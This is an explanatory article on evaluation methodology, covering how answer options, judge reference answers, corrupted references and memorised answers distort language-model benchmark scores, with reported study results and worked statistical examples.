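A model should score lower with 100 options than with four even if its knowledge is the same, because it has 99 chances, instead of three, to mistake a correct sentence for the incorrect one. Gemini 3 Pro's uncorrected score with four options was 98.8%. If each comparison carried the same independent risk of error, its score with 100 would be 0.988³³, or about 67%, but it scored 86%. The drop alone is therefore weak evidence of inflation, although Lee and Son treat it as a measure of how much the four-option score overstates competence. The change in the models' ranking is more informative. HyperCLOVA X beat A.X with four options but did far worse with 100, where it had largely stopped comparing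 the sentences and roughly 63% of its choices were among the first ten.

Benchmark builders can also check their options for cues before releasing a test. *SciCustom* (2026), a system for generating science questions, tested Claude Opus 4.6 with the options and a simplified question but without the supporting context. The model scored 22%, close to chance. This low score is a good sign, but a model that hasn't trained on the options may miss cues that a trained one would find. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 23% from the options alone before training and 41% after. GoldenSwag was built from HellaSwag partly to remove such cues, but its options were harder to exploit only for untrained models and were easier for the trained model.

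## Reference answers given to a model that grades

When a benchmark lets models answer freely instead of choosing among options, a judge model often grades the responses, with the correct answer included in its prompt. This reference answer can change the tested model's score by changing which responses the judge accepts.

### The judge's accuracy and the model's score

A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right, usually measured by comparing them with human verdicts. The tested model's score is the share of its answers that the judge accepts. Suppose a share *c* of the answers is correct, and the judge wrongly accepts a share *a* of the bad answers and wrongly rejects a share *r* of the good ones:

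measured score = *c* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*) × *a*

The table applies this to a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right.

| Judge | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Judge's accuracy | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without a reference | 12 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 82% | 66% |
| A, with a reference | 2 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 92% | 56% |
| B, without a reference | 10 of 40 | 10 of 60 | 80% | 60% |

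The reference makes judge A more accurate and lowers the model's score by 10 points. Judge B is the least accurate, but its errors happen to cancel, so the score is exactly right. With the same error rates, a model with only 20 correct answers would score about 37%.

Judge A gives scores that are too high when it has no reference, whereas the usual worry is that a tested model will score too high when it can read one.

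### How much a correct reference helps

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had analysts with finance degrees grade 1,200 answers to questions on mathematics, reasoning and finance. Five models then judged the answers, one at a time and in pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table shows how well the models agreed with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which, like Scott's π, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

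| Judge | Single, no reference | Single, human reference | Pairs, no reference | Pairs, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

With a human-written reference, the small Qwen model agreed with the analysts more closely than GPT-4o did without one. The analysts had the same references, though, which may explain some of the agreement.

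The judges did more than compare wording. A program that picked whichever answer in a pair was closer to the reference scored at most 0.38 across the similarity measures that Krumdick and colleagues tried, and 0.02 with BLEU.

Weaker judges tend to gain more from a reference, and the gain depends heavily on how the prompt tells them to use it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eleven open models choose the better of two answers on five datasets with human verdicts. The references came from GPT-4o. The judges' average accuracy was 72.3% with a standard prompt and 79.1% with a reference and detailed instructions for using it. An older prompt that included the reference but little guidance reached only 74.0%.

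Part of the gain came from a better prompt rather than from the reference. Llama-3-8b improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, but it had already reached 72.3% with the better prompt and no reference. Llama-3.1-70b, the best of the eleven models, gained 0.3 points from adding the reference to the better prompt.

The detailed instructions also tell the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. Another prompt, which told the judge only to pick the answer more like the reference, reached 77.7% accuracy, so people mostly preferred the answer more like GPT-4o's on these datasets. But such a judge might score a model trained to imitate GPT-4o too highly, and its average accuracy would not reveal this.

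### The official patch as a reference

In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge grades code better when it can read the official fix. Their benchmark has 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. The judge, built on Claude Opus 4.5, reads each submission and can run it. It graded the same submissions with and without access to the official fix.

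| Type of submission | Wrongly accepted, no patch | Wrongly accepted, with patch | Wrongly rejected, no patch | Wrongly rejected, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that fixes the issue | 14.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Tests written by the agent | 34.9% | 35.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The patch therefore seems to make the judge stricter about code without making it reject good work. It also lowered the agents' average code score from 68.4% to 64.0%, and from 82.7% to 64.3% in a harder version where the agents also had to install the software and write the tests. Almost all of the difference came from the part of the grade based on reading the code rather than running it.

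These error rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because Guan and colleagues counted a verdict as wrong whenever it disagreed with the benchmark's test script. Elsewhere in the paper, human reviewers examined 93 disagreements between the judge and the script over code, and sided with the judge in 94.6% and with the script in 2.2%. Many of the "wrongly accepted" fixes were therefore probably correct but failed tests that were too narrow.

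In one example from Django, a framework for building websites, the script failed an agent's fix. With the official patch, the judge recognized the fix as equivalent and gave it 4 points out of 4, which the paper counts as an error. Without the patch, the judge gave it 1 point because the agent had left unresolved merge conflicts in a test file.

The low rate of wrong rejections has a related weakness, because it covers only submissions that passed the script. If a judge relied too much on the official patch, its wrong rejections would mostly be of valid fixes that work differently from the patch, and the script may fail many of those too. A separate check of 113 code submissions gives better evidence. People agreed with the judge's verdict 95.6% of the time when the judge had the patch, but there is no comparable figure for the judge without the patch.

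### A false solution in the answer key

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. They marked every answer three times, once with no solution, once with the official solution and once with a false one. Another model made the false solutions by altering the official answer, for example flipping its sign or multiplying it by ten.

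The table shows the average difference between a judge's mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available. Individual human markers differed from the group's majority verdict by 0.051.

| Judge | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
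| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Every judge graded much less accurately with a false solution than with none. Human markers gave full marks to 652 answers, so any marks a judge withheld on those answers were errors. The judges withheld roughly 4% to 12% of the marks when given no solution or the official one, and 29% to 60% when given a false one. With a false solution, a perfect set of answers would therefore have scored between 40% and 71%.

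The judges still ranked the answers roughly correctly. For GPT-5.2, the rank correlation with human marks was 0.80 when it was given no solution, 0.86 with the official solution and 0.64 with the false one. Judges usually reject a wrong answer whichever solution they are given, and they sometimes accept a right answer even when given a false solution.

### Lower error without better grading

Yeadon and colleagues also had the models give marks out of 100 to 55 sets of short physics essays. When the prompt included sample essays with their human marks, the error of the five judges' average mark fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2. But the rank correlation with the human marks stayed near zero (0.09 without the samples or any marking guidance, 0.03 with both). The samples helped the judges match the usual level of the human marks, but did not help them tell which essays were better.

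The human markers hardly agreed on that either, with an average rank correlation of 0.05 between pairs of markers. When agreement is this low, the judges should be compared with a script that gives every set the average human mark. From the published spread of human marks and the low agreement between markers, we estimate that this script would be off by about 2.3 marks, which is less than the judges' error.

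### Judges that overrule the reference

So far, judges seem to trust a false reference too much, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave thirteen judges questions from four collections and replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, for example, they replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell. They counted a verdict as correct if it agreed with the supplied reference, so the judge was supposed to accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

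Replacing the reference answers in SciQ, a set of science questions, with random answers of the same type lowered GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Larger models were not consistently better at following the reference.

GPT-4o's verdicts were far from random, even though its accuracy of 49.8% is about what coin-flipping would give. The next table separates the two kinds of answer that the judges graded against a false reference. Its first three rows show how a judge would grade if it followed a simple rule perfectly.

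| Judge, given a false reference | Rejects the true answer | Accepts the answer that matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Follows only the reference | 100% | 100% |
| Follows only its own knowledge | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts only what satisfies both | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.1% | 47.1% |

GPT-5 followed the false reference. GPT-4o behaved as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true, so it marked true answers wrong for not matching and marked false answers wrong even when they matched.

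This explains much of the conflict with the physics study. Many of GPT-3.5's physics answers were right, and probably few of the wrong ones contained the same error as the false solution. The study could therefore show judges rejecting correct answers, but it could hardly test whether they would accept a wrong answer that matched the false solution. When Krumdick and colleagues gave their judges deliberately wrong references, the judges likewise rejected many correct answers but accepted few incorrect ones.

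The judges' prior knowledge also matters. When Lee and colleagues replaced the random answers with plausible wrong ones, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ rose from 49.8% to 77.1%. When the new reference was the judge's own answer to the question, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. On questions about current facts, judges followed swapped references more readily when the facts were ones that change often. The physics judges probably had little knowledge that clearly contradicted the false solution, since they had to give a mark without written reasoning and a calculation that is off by a factor of ten may look fine at a glance.

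The judges' instructions also differed. Those in the physics prompt were to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely only on the reference, its loss on SciQ with random swaps shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2 points, because its reasoning led it to reject the swapped reference as false. Yet a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason reached 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version.

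### Which judge is better depends on why the reference is wrong

If a correct verdict means one that is true of the world, each accuracy figure for the swapped references has to be subtracted from 100%, so GPT-5 would be right 4.7% of the time and GPT-4o 50.2%. A judge is right to follow the reference when a fact has changed since the judge was trained, or when a benchmark deliberately asks about an imaginary world, but not when the answer key contains a mistake.

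The two judges are about equally bad at grading a model that answers truthfully. GPT-4o would accept 14.5% of its answers and GPT-5 8.2%, although the judges' accuracies under the paper's definition are 45 points apart. When given the correct references instead, both judges accepted more than 95% of the true answers.

Answer keys can contain many mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers GPT-4 had written for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a popular test of chat models, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. If all 15 gave a wrong final answer, a pass-or-fail judge that always followed the key would give a perfect model at most 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. A model that made the same mistakes as GPT-4 could score higher.

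### References that leave something out

A correct but incomplete reference can mislead the judge. The judge may accept partial answers if the reference omits part of what the question requires, or reject good answers if it omits other correct ones.

*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) initially had some references that lacked the solution. Its puzzles come from a website where each puzzle's author marks the correct answer. People there usually hide the solution in a spoiler block, so the researchers used the first such block as the reference. In about 10% of answers with several blocks, the first block contained only a step in the reasoning. For one puzzle, the reference was "B and A in a Bacon cipher", but the solution, "TRON", appeared three blocks later.

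The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 extract the complete final answer from each accepted solution, and graded the same model outputs again.

| Tested model | Score with first spoiler block | Score with complete reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.0% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 62.9% |

The fragments had let the judge accept partial answers to puzzles with several parts. Opus 5.5's drop amounts to about seven of the 254 puzzles. Changing the references didn't change the models' ranking, but it moved scores by up to 2.8 points, compared with at most 1.6 points for switching among three strong judges. The fragments also made favouritism easier. With fragments, Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge scored Anthropic's models 1.4 points higher than the other two judges did, but with complete references the difference was 0.3 points.

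The same kind of reference can make a judge too strict. A judge that saw only the Bacon cipher fragment would probably reject "TRON". This rarely happened here because the judge could also read the full accepted solution. Sharma and colleagues expect larger effects on benchmarks where the judge sees only a short reference.

A reference that omits acceptable alternatives can lead judges to reject them, because it doesn't specify how far an answer may depart from it. In the physics study, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero when the judges had no solution, but to only 2 when they had the official one. However, the number of answers that got full marks from the humans but zero from all five judges rose from 9 to 12. Yeadon and colleagues trace such rejections to rough estimates, unexpected wording in explanations, and rounding, as when the judges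 rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook gives 9.4.

An answer key can deal with both problems by listing every required part, the acceptable alternatives and the tolerance for numbers, but it may still miss some alternatives. One of the puzzle benchmark's creators estimates that about 5% of its puzzles have more than one valid answer, and the benchmark credits only the one the puzzle's author accepted.

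### The judge's own answer as the reference

When no human-written reference exists, evaluators sometimes have the judge answer the question first and then use its answer as the reference. Shi and colleagues found that this raised average accuracy only from 72.3% to 73.3%, but that average combines very different results for questions the judge can answer and those it can't.

Krumdick and colleagues separated the two. The figures are again Cohen's kappa, for choosing the right answer from a pair.

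| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

Each of these judges graded much better when given a correct answer that it had produced itself, perhaps because it then only had to compare answers instead of solving the problem while grading. When its own answer was wrong, the judge had a false reference that matched what it would have answered anyway, and judges follow that kind most readily.

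Each drop from "no reference" to "own answer" in the table is within the margin of error, but all five judges in the study showed a drop. When the judges graded answers one at a time, their own wrong answers did no clear harm, and four of the five did slightly better with them than with no reference. In both cases, though, agreement was much lower than with a human reference. A judge's own answers are therefore least useful on the hardest questions, which often separate the best models.

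Reference answers can also inflate some scores. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, and that using their own answers as references made this worse. The same could happen with a tested model that is closely related to the judge and makes similar mistakes.

A person doesn't have to write every reference to prevent this. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges reached an average kappa of 0.61 with GPT-4o's human-checked answers as references and 0.69 with human-written ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reached 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

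## Comparing the cases: how to design and read a test with and without the reference

In most of the seven cases, removing the reference from the prompt also changes the task, so the difference in scores doesn't measure only what the reference contributed.

| Reference | Can the model still do the task without it? | What copying earns | Most informative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gcc's assembly | Yes, from the C source, but it loses the assembly conventions | 100% correct, 1.00× speed | Speed over gcc, with a margin for timing noise |
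| PyTorch program | No, the program is the specification | 100% correct, about 1.00× speed | Tracing which kernels did the work |
| Draft translation or decompiled code | Yes, from the source text or machine code | The draft's own score, from under 5% to 87% for decompiled code | Errors fixed and errors introduced, compared with the draft |
| Fix or hint in a bug report | Usually, unless the tests need names that only the fix contains | About 15% on SWE-bench Verified, 100% with the official patch | Cutting out the solution, keeping the names and rerunning |
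| Suggested answer | Yes, and it loses nothing else | 100% if the hint is right, 0% if it is wrong | A wrong hint |
| Answer options | Mostly, but some questions make no sense without them | One in k, by picking at random | Free-form answers |
| Answer key for a judge | Yes, since only the judge reads it | Nothing, since the tested model can't copy it | A false key, with separate counts for true answers and matching answers |

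How far a score drops without the reference depends on what remains in the prompt. When Wei and colleagues removed gcc's assembly from the prompt, SuperCoder's pass rate fell from 95% to zero. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026), a model's ratings of image captions agreed with people's almost as well without reference captions (58.6, where 100 is perfect agreement) as with them (60.5), presumably because the model still had the image.

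*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of models that transfer knowledge between data tables, says that measuring the value of a piece of information requires an alternative version that removes it, preserves everything else that is useful and keeps the same set-up. Deleting gcc's assembly removes the conventions along with the solution, while planting an error in it preserves almost everything, including most of the solution. A single alternative rarely removes the information and preserves the rest, so an evaluator needs several.

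### State the claim, then score a copy

The claim comes first because it decides whether the score with the reference or the score without it counts.

The copy-only score comes next because it takes almost no work to compute and can change how to interpret every later score. O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, tested a system that looks up passages in a collection of notes and adds them to a model's prompt. On 510 questions, ten models named 26.5% of the expected items on average without the passages and about 92% with them. O'Hare then scored the passages themselves as if they were answers. They contained 96.4% of the expected items, more than any model's answers did.

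This doesn't prove that the models only copied. A question might ask which component a project needs when one passage names the module the project uses and another names the component this module requires. A model that connects the two statements gets the same credit as a script that returns the whole text. O'Hare therefore also had a model judge answer quality in a separate experiment, where the passages raised the score by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 5.

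The prompt without the reference needs a copy-only score too. In O'Hare's test, the questions alone gave away 35 of the 1,136 expected items.

### Five versions of every prompt

The evaluator then runs every task in five versions, with the same model, instructions, limits and scoring.

| Version | What it adds to the task | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | Nothing | – | – |
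| Specification only | Names and formats that the scoring requires | No reference | What clarifying the task is worth |
| Unrelated text | The specification, plus filler that makes it as long as the reference | Specification only | What a longer prompt costs or gains |
| Full reference | The reference | Unrelated text | What the rest of the reference's content is worth |
| Corrupted reference | The reference with a planted error | No reference, counting the error instead of passes | How often the model copies at that place |

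In the specification-only case, more specification may not help. In *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 11 of 26 tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark without hints. With declarations, it solved between 2 and 9, depending on which identifiers they covered. Each figure comes from one run per task, so chance may explain part of the drop.

If a reference has several parts, the evaluator can remove each part from the full prompt and also supply each part alone. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) did both for six kinds of background information about 61 theorems, using 13 versions of each prompt to generate 793 conjectures. The two methods can produce different results when parts overlap. If a file path reveals a function's name, removing the name from the full prompt may have no effect, while supplying the name alone may help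 a lot.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) reports an experiment close to this whole design. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters attempted competition mathematics problems, either from scratch or after reading four candidate solutions. When all four candidates were wrong, it got 15.5% right, compared with 27.7% from scratch.

The wrong solutions seem to have misled the model, but much of the harm may have come from the longer prompt or the changed instructions. When Farmanfarmaian replaced them with equally long solutions to other problems, accuracy was still 16.4 points lower than when the model worked from scratch (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 24.1). In O'Hare's test, by contrast, any well-formed passage from the notes improved the judged answers, even if it was the wrong one.

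*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends this kind of control for studies of worked examples because it takes only one more pass through the model per example. That study uses random text, which controls for length but not for form. Farmanfarmaian's filler looked like a real reference, but it contained answers that the model could copy, and 104 of the model's 192 wrong outputs matched one of those answers. An evaluator who has the resources for both kinds of filler should run both.

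A test with a corrupted reference needs a count of matching wrong answers without the reference, because models repeat their own mistakes. On one of Farmanfarmaian's two problem sets, 84.5% of the wrong answers given after reading four wrong solutions matched one of those solutions, but so did 37.1% of the wrong answers given from scratch, so the first figure alone would overstate copying. When Farmanfarmaian changed only the final answer stated for a candidate and kept its reasoning, the model gave the planted answer 6.8 percentage points more often than before (95% interval 2.3 to 11.8).

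A planted error should be one that the model seldom makes by itself. Swapping the whole reference can also reveal whether the model reads it correctly. In *CrossProjection* (2026), a test on architectural drawings, two models scored 36% to 84% with a reference drawing and 20% to 28% with a blank image instead. Guessing would score 25%, so the models used the drawing. To test whether they followed it, the evaluators also changed the object the drawing pointed to and checked whether the answer changed correctly.

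Two problems can distort all of these comparisons. The model may work less when it has a reference. Farmanfarmaian's model wrote an average of 1,737 tokens after reading four wrong solutions and 8,310 when it started from scratch, although the limit was the same. The scoring program may also count an answer the model quotes from a candidate as the model's own. When the program took the first answer in each response, showing the candidates' reasoning as well as their answers seemed to add 16.1 points on sets with at least two correct candidates. When it took the last answer, the benefit was 0.8 points.

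A test can also reveal the answer options late. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) lets a model start on a question about a video without the options, then rewinds its work and reveals them either halfway through or at the last step. If the options help when revealed at the last step, they are helping the model choose an answer. If they help much more when revealed halfway, they are probably also guiding its search.

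### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 200 bug reports, each with a suggested fix. A script that applies every suggestion exactly as written passes 80 tasks, so the copy-only score is 40%. A model tries each task once with the suggestion and once without it.

| | Passes without the reference | Fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with the reference** | 65 | 55 |
| **Fails with it** | 5 | 75 |

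The model passes 120 tasks (60%) with the reference and 70 (35%) without it, a reference gap of 25 points.

The uncertainty depends on the 60 tasks where the results differ. Score each task +1 if the model passes only with the reference, −1 if it passes only without it and 0 otherwise. The scores add up to 50 and their squares to 60. The standard error of the average is then:

√(60 − 50² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 0.034, or 3.4 points

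Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 18 to 32 points. With only the two totals, a reader would have to treat them as results from separate sets of tasks, which gives a standard error of 4.8 points and an interval of about 16 to 34. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it takes no additional runs.

Suppose the model passes 90 tasks when the prompt adds only the names that the tests call. Clarifying the task then accounts for 20 passes, or 10 of the 25 points, and leaves 15 points unexplained. If the model passes 84 with the names and unrelated text, the longer prompt lowered the score by 3 points, so the rest of the reference's content added 18 points rather than 15. Each of these differences needs its own four-way table, because the totals alone aren't enough to compute a paired interval.

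Finally, the evaluator plants an error in every suggestion. The error appears in 48 of the 200 outputs with a suggestion and 2 of the 200 without one, so the adoption rate is 24% − 1% = 23 percentage points.

Subtracting the 23-point adoption rate from the 25-point gap doesn't show how much of the gap copying explains. The gap counts tasks on which the result changed, while the adoption rate counts outputs that contain the error, including outputs for tasks the model could have solved anyway. With the same adoption rate, all 48 outputs could be for the 65 tasks that the model passes either way, and this evidence would then link none of the gap to copying. They could also all be for the 55 tasks that it passes only with the reference, and copying could then explain most of the gap.

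The adoption rate also misses copies in which the model corrected the planted error. The evaluator can sort the 48 outputs into the four cells of the table. If 35 of them belong to the 55 tasks passed only with the reference, copying is a plausible but not certain explanation for those 35, because the outputs come from a separate run.

If someone claims that the model fixes 60% of such bugs from an adequately specified report, the correct figure is 45%. The claim is inflated by 15 points whether the model copied the suggestions or learned from them.

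Real tables of this kind also have a cell for tasks passed only without the reference. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared five models' answers to questions about long recordings, with and without options. The free answer was partly right in 39% of all cases. The models succeeded both ways in another 21%, only with options in 19%, only without them in 6%, and neither way in 15%. Subtracting the 6% from the 19% gives a gap of 13 points, which doesn't show how often models succeeded only without options. On one question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

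### How many attempts and how many tasks

Some of the 60 tasks that changed would have changed even if the evaluator had run the same prompt twice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise, which comes from randomness in a model's answers, from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, the noise from the answers is usually larger. The evaluator can reduce it by running each task several times and averaging the results.

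Wang calculates this for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same arithmetic applies when comparing one model under two prompts.

If a model attempts each of 200 tasks five times, the evaluator should average the attempts at each task and then calculate the standard error across the 200 averages, because attempts at the same task are not independent. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to steady the results. Doing so changes the model's behavior and can replace noise that averaging would remove with noise that averaging can't remove.

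Related tasks need a similar correction. If several tasks come from the same software project or the same passage of text, the model tends to pass or fail them together. Miller's example is DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large.

In the example with 200 bug reports, suppose the tasks come from 20 projects with 10 tasks each, and the reference's effects on two tasks from the same project have a correlation of 0.2. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the standard error rises from 3.4 to 5.8 points. The interval for the gap widens from 18 to 32 points to about 14 to 36. Farmanfarmaian's 220 sets of wrong solutions came from only 55 problems, and only about 20 of those showed any difference between the two conditions, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 220 independent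 sets.

How many tasks a test needs depends mostly on the smallest gap it should detect. For an 80% chance of finding a gap at the 5% level, with one attempt per task and unrelated tasks, Miller's formula becomes:

tasks needed = 7.85 × (share of tasks that change − gap²) ÷ gap²

If the result changes on 30% of tasks, as in the example, detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 230 tasks, and detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 930. So 200 tasks are more than enough to detect the total gap of 25 points, slightly too few for the 10 points from clarifying the task, and far too few for the 3 points from the longer prompt.

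Five versions of a prompt allow ten pairwise comparisons. If all ten true differences were zero and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would still be 40%. The evaluator should choose the two or three comparisons that test the claim before running anything, or correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies such a correction to every pair of models, so that nobody can report only the favorable comparisons. It also calculates sample sizes and handles repeated attempts.

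The full design need not be expensive. The experiments in *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* covered three models and five benchmarks, with one run per task, and used about $2,300 of model access. If money is short, it makes sense to reduce the number of versions before the number of attempts, because clear results for three versions are more useful than noisy results for all five.

### When the ranking of models changes

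A reference that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but one that raises some scores more than others can. Suppose model A scores 60% with the reference and 35% without it, while model B scores 55% and 45%. Model A leads by 5 points with the reference and trails by 10 without it.

To report a reversal, an evaluator has to show that both the lead and the deficit are larger than chance would produce. It is easier to show that the models benefit differently from the reference. Here the gaps are 25 and 10 points, a difference of 15. If each gap has a standard error of 3.4 points and the two are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 5 to 25. Model A therefore depends more on the reference, even if the 5-point lead is noise. The same-task pairing also works for larger groups of models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model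 Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formulas for comparing them on one test.

Removing answer options sometimes reorders models and sometimes only lowers their scores. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that models rank differently on questions about images when they answer freely. The researchers then gave each model its own free answer along with the options. Most models improved on their free answers, but this didn't consistently restore the original ranking. In *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test on videos of tutoring sessions, two models lost 12.1 and 11.7 points without options, and both remained better at the same kind of question. Because these drops are so similar, the options would hardly affect a choice between the two models, but they would affect an estimate of how well either one understands tutoring.

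### Models that trained on references

SuperCoder's drop to zero has three possible causes: a missing ability, dependence on the reference or an unfamiliar prompt. To separate them, an evaluator would train one copy of the model with references and another without, then test both copies and the original model each way. Half of those results are missing:

| Pass rate | Tested with gcc's assembly | Tested with C only |
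|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 61.4% | Not published |
| Trained with gcc's assembly | 95.0% | 0% |
| Trained with C only | Not tested | Not tested |

If a copy trained on prompts containing only the C program also scored zero on such prompts, the task would probably be too hard for a model of that size. If it scored 40%, the model could learn to compile, and SuperCoder's zero would have to come from its training. Testing SuperCoder with gcc's assembly for a different program would then help show whether it fails because it depends on the reference or because the C-only prompt is unfamiliar, since the new prompt would look like those in training but would not contain the solution.

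A change of format alone can lower scores. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models on questions with two or four options and tested them on questions with ten. Adding invented options to bring the training questions up to ten raised the scores, and it worked about as well whether the options came from the model being trained or from a stronger one. The improvement therefore came mainly from matching the test format rather than from better information.

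Training with references doesn't always make a model depend on them. *QuestA* (2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems with part of the solution in the prompt as a hint, then tested it without hints. The model averaged 63.26, compared with 60.44 for a copy trained on the same problems without hints and 53.14 for the original model. The hints probably helped because they let the model sometimes solve hard problems, and reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from.

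How the hints are given seems to matter more. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model that always had the full reasoning in its training prompts did better when the test also included correct hints. Without them it scored 33.6, while a model that had received hints only after failing scored 38.4. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), training with fixed hints gave an average of 60.8, and training with gradually withdrawn hints gave 62.6. The paper takes this as evidence that models learn general strategies and not shortcuts, but it is at least as good evidence that fixed hints leave models somewhat dependent on them.

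An evaluator who can read a model's probabilities can measure its reliance on a hint more directly. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a correct solution that the model wrote with a hint and calculates how much more probable the hint made it. If the solution is about as probable without the hint, the model hardly relied on the hint. Unlike a difference in pass rates, this measure works for a single solution.

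### Answers that the model remembers

A model that remembers the answers from its training has a reference even when the prompt contains none. Its score without the reference is then too high, which makes the gap between the two scores too small.

In the example with 200 tasks, suppose the model passed 20 of the 65 tasks in the upper left cell only because it had memorized the official fix. Without that memorization, it would pass 50 tasks instead of 70 when the prompt has no reference, and the gap would be 35 points instead of 25. Memorization can also lower the adoption rate, because a model that has memorized the right fix is less likely to copy a wrong one.

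Tests of retrieval systems, which find documents for a model to read before it answers, show how large the effect can be. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, asked GPT-5 questions from three benchmarks, first without documents and then with the right ones. They then replaced the names of people, places and other things in the questions and documents with invented ones and repeated the test.

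| GPT-5 | No documents | Right documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, original | 50.0% | 83.8% | 33.8 |
| HotpotQA, invented names | 1.4% | 43.2% | 41.8 |
| WikiHop, original | 62.9% | 82.9% | 20.0 |
| WikiHop, invented names | 11.4% | 57.1% | 45.7 |
| QASC, original | 75.0% | 93.0% | 18.0 |
| QASC, invented names | 14.0% | 85.0% | 71.0 |

Four retrieval systems scored between 83.8% and 86.5% with GPT-5 on the original HotpotQA questions, but between 29.7% and 47.3% on questions with invented names. Most of the differences between the systems therefore did not show up on the original benchmark.

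The new questions aren't equivalent to the old ones, though. Even with the right documents, GPT-5 answered only 43.2% of the new HotpotQA questions correctly, about half its original score, so the replacement must have made many questions harder or spoiled them. Also, a model that answers correctly without documents may know the fact from elsewhere rather than from memorizing the benchmark. That distinction doesn't matter in a test of retrieval, but it does in a test of knowledge, which is meant to measure whether the model knows the fact rather than whether it has memorized the answer key.

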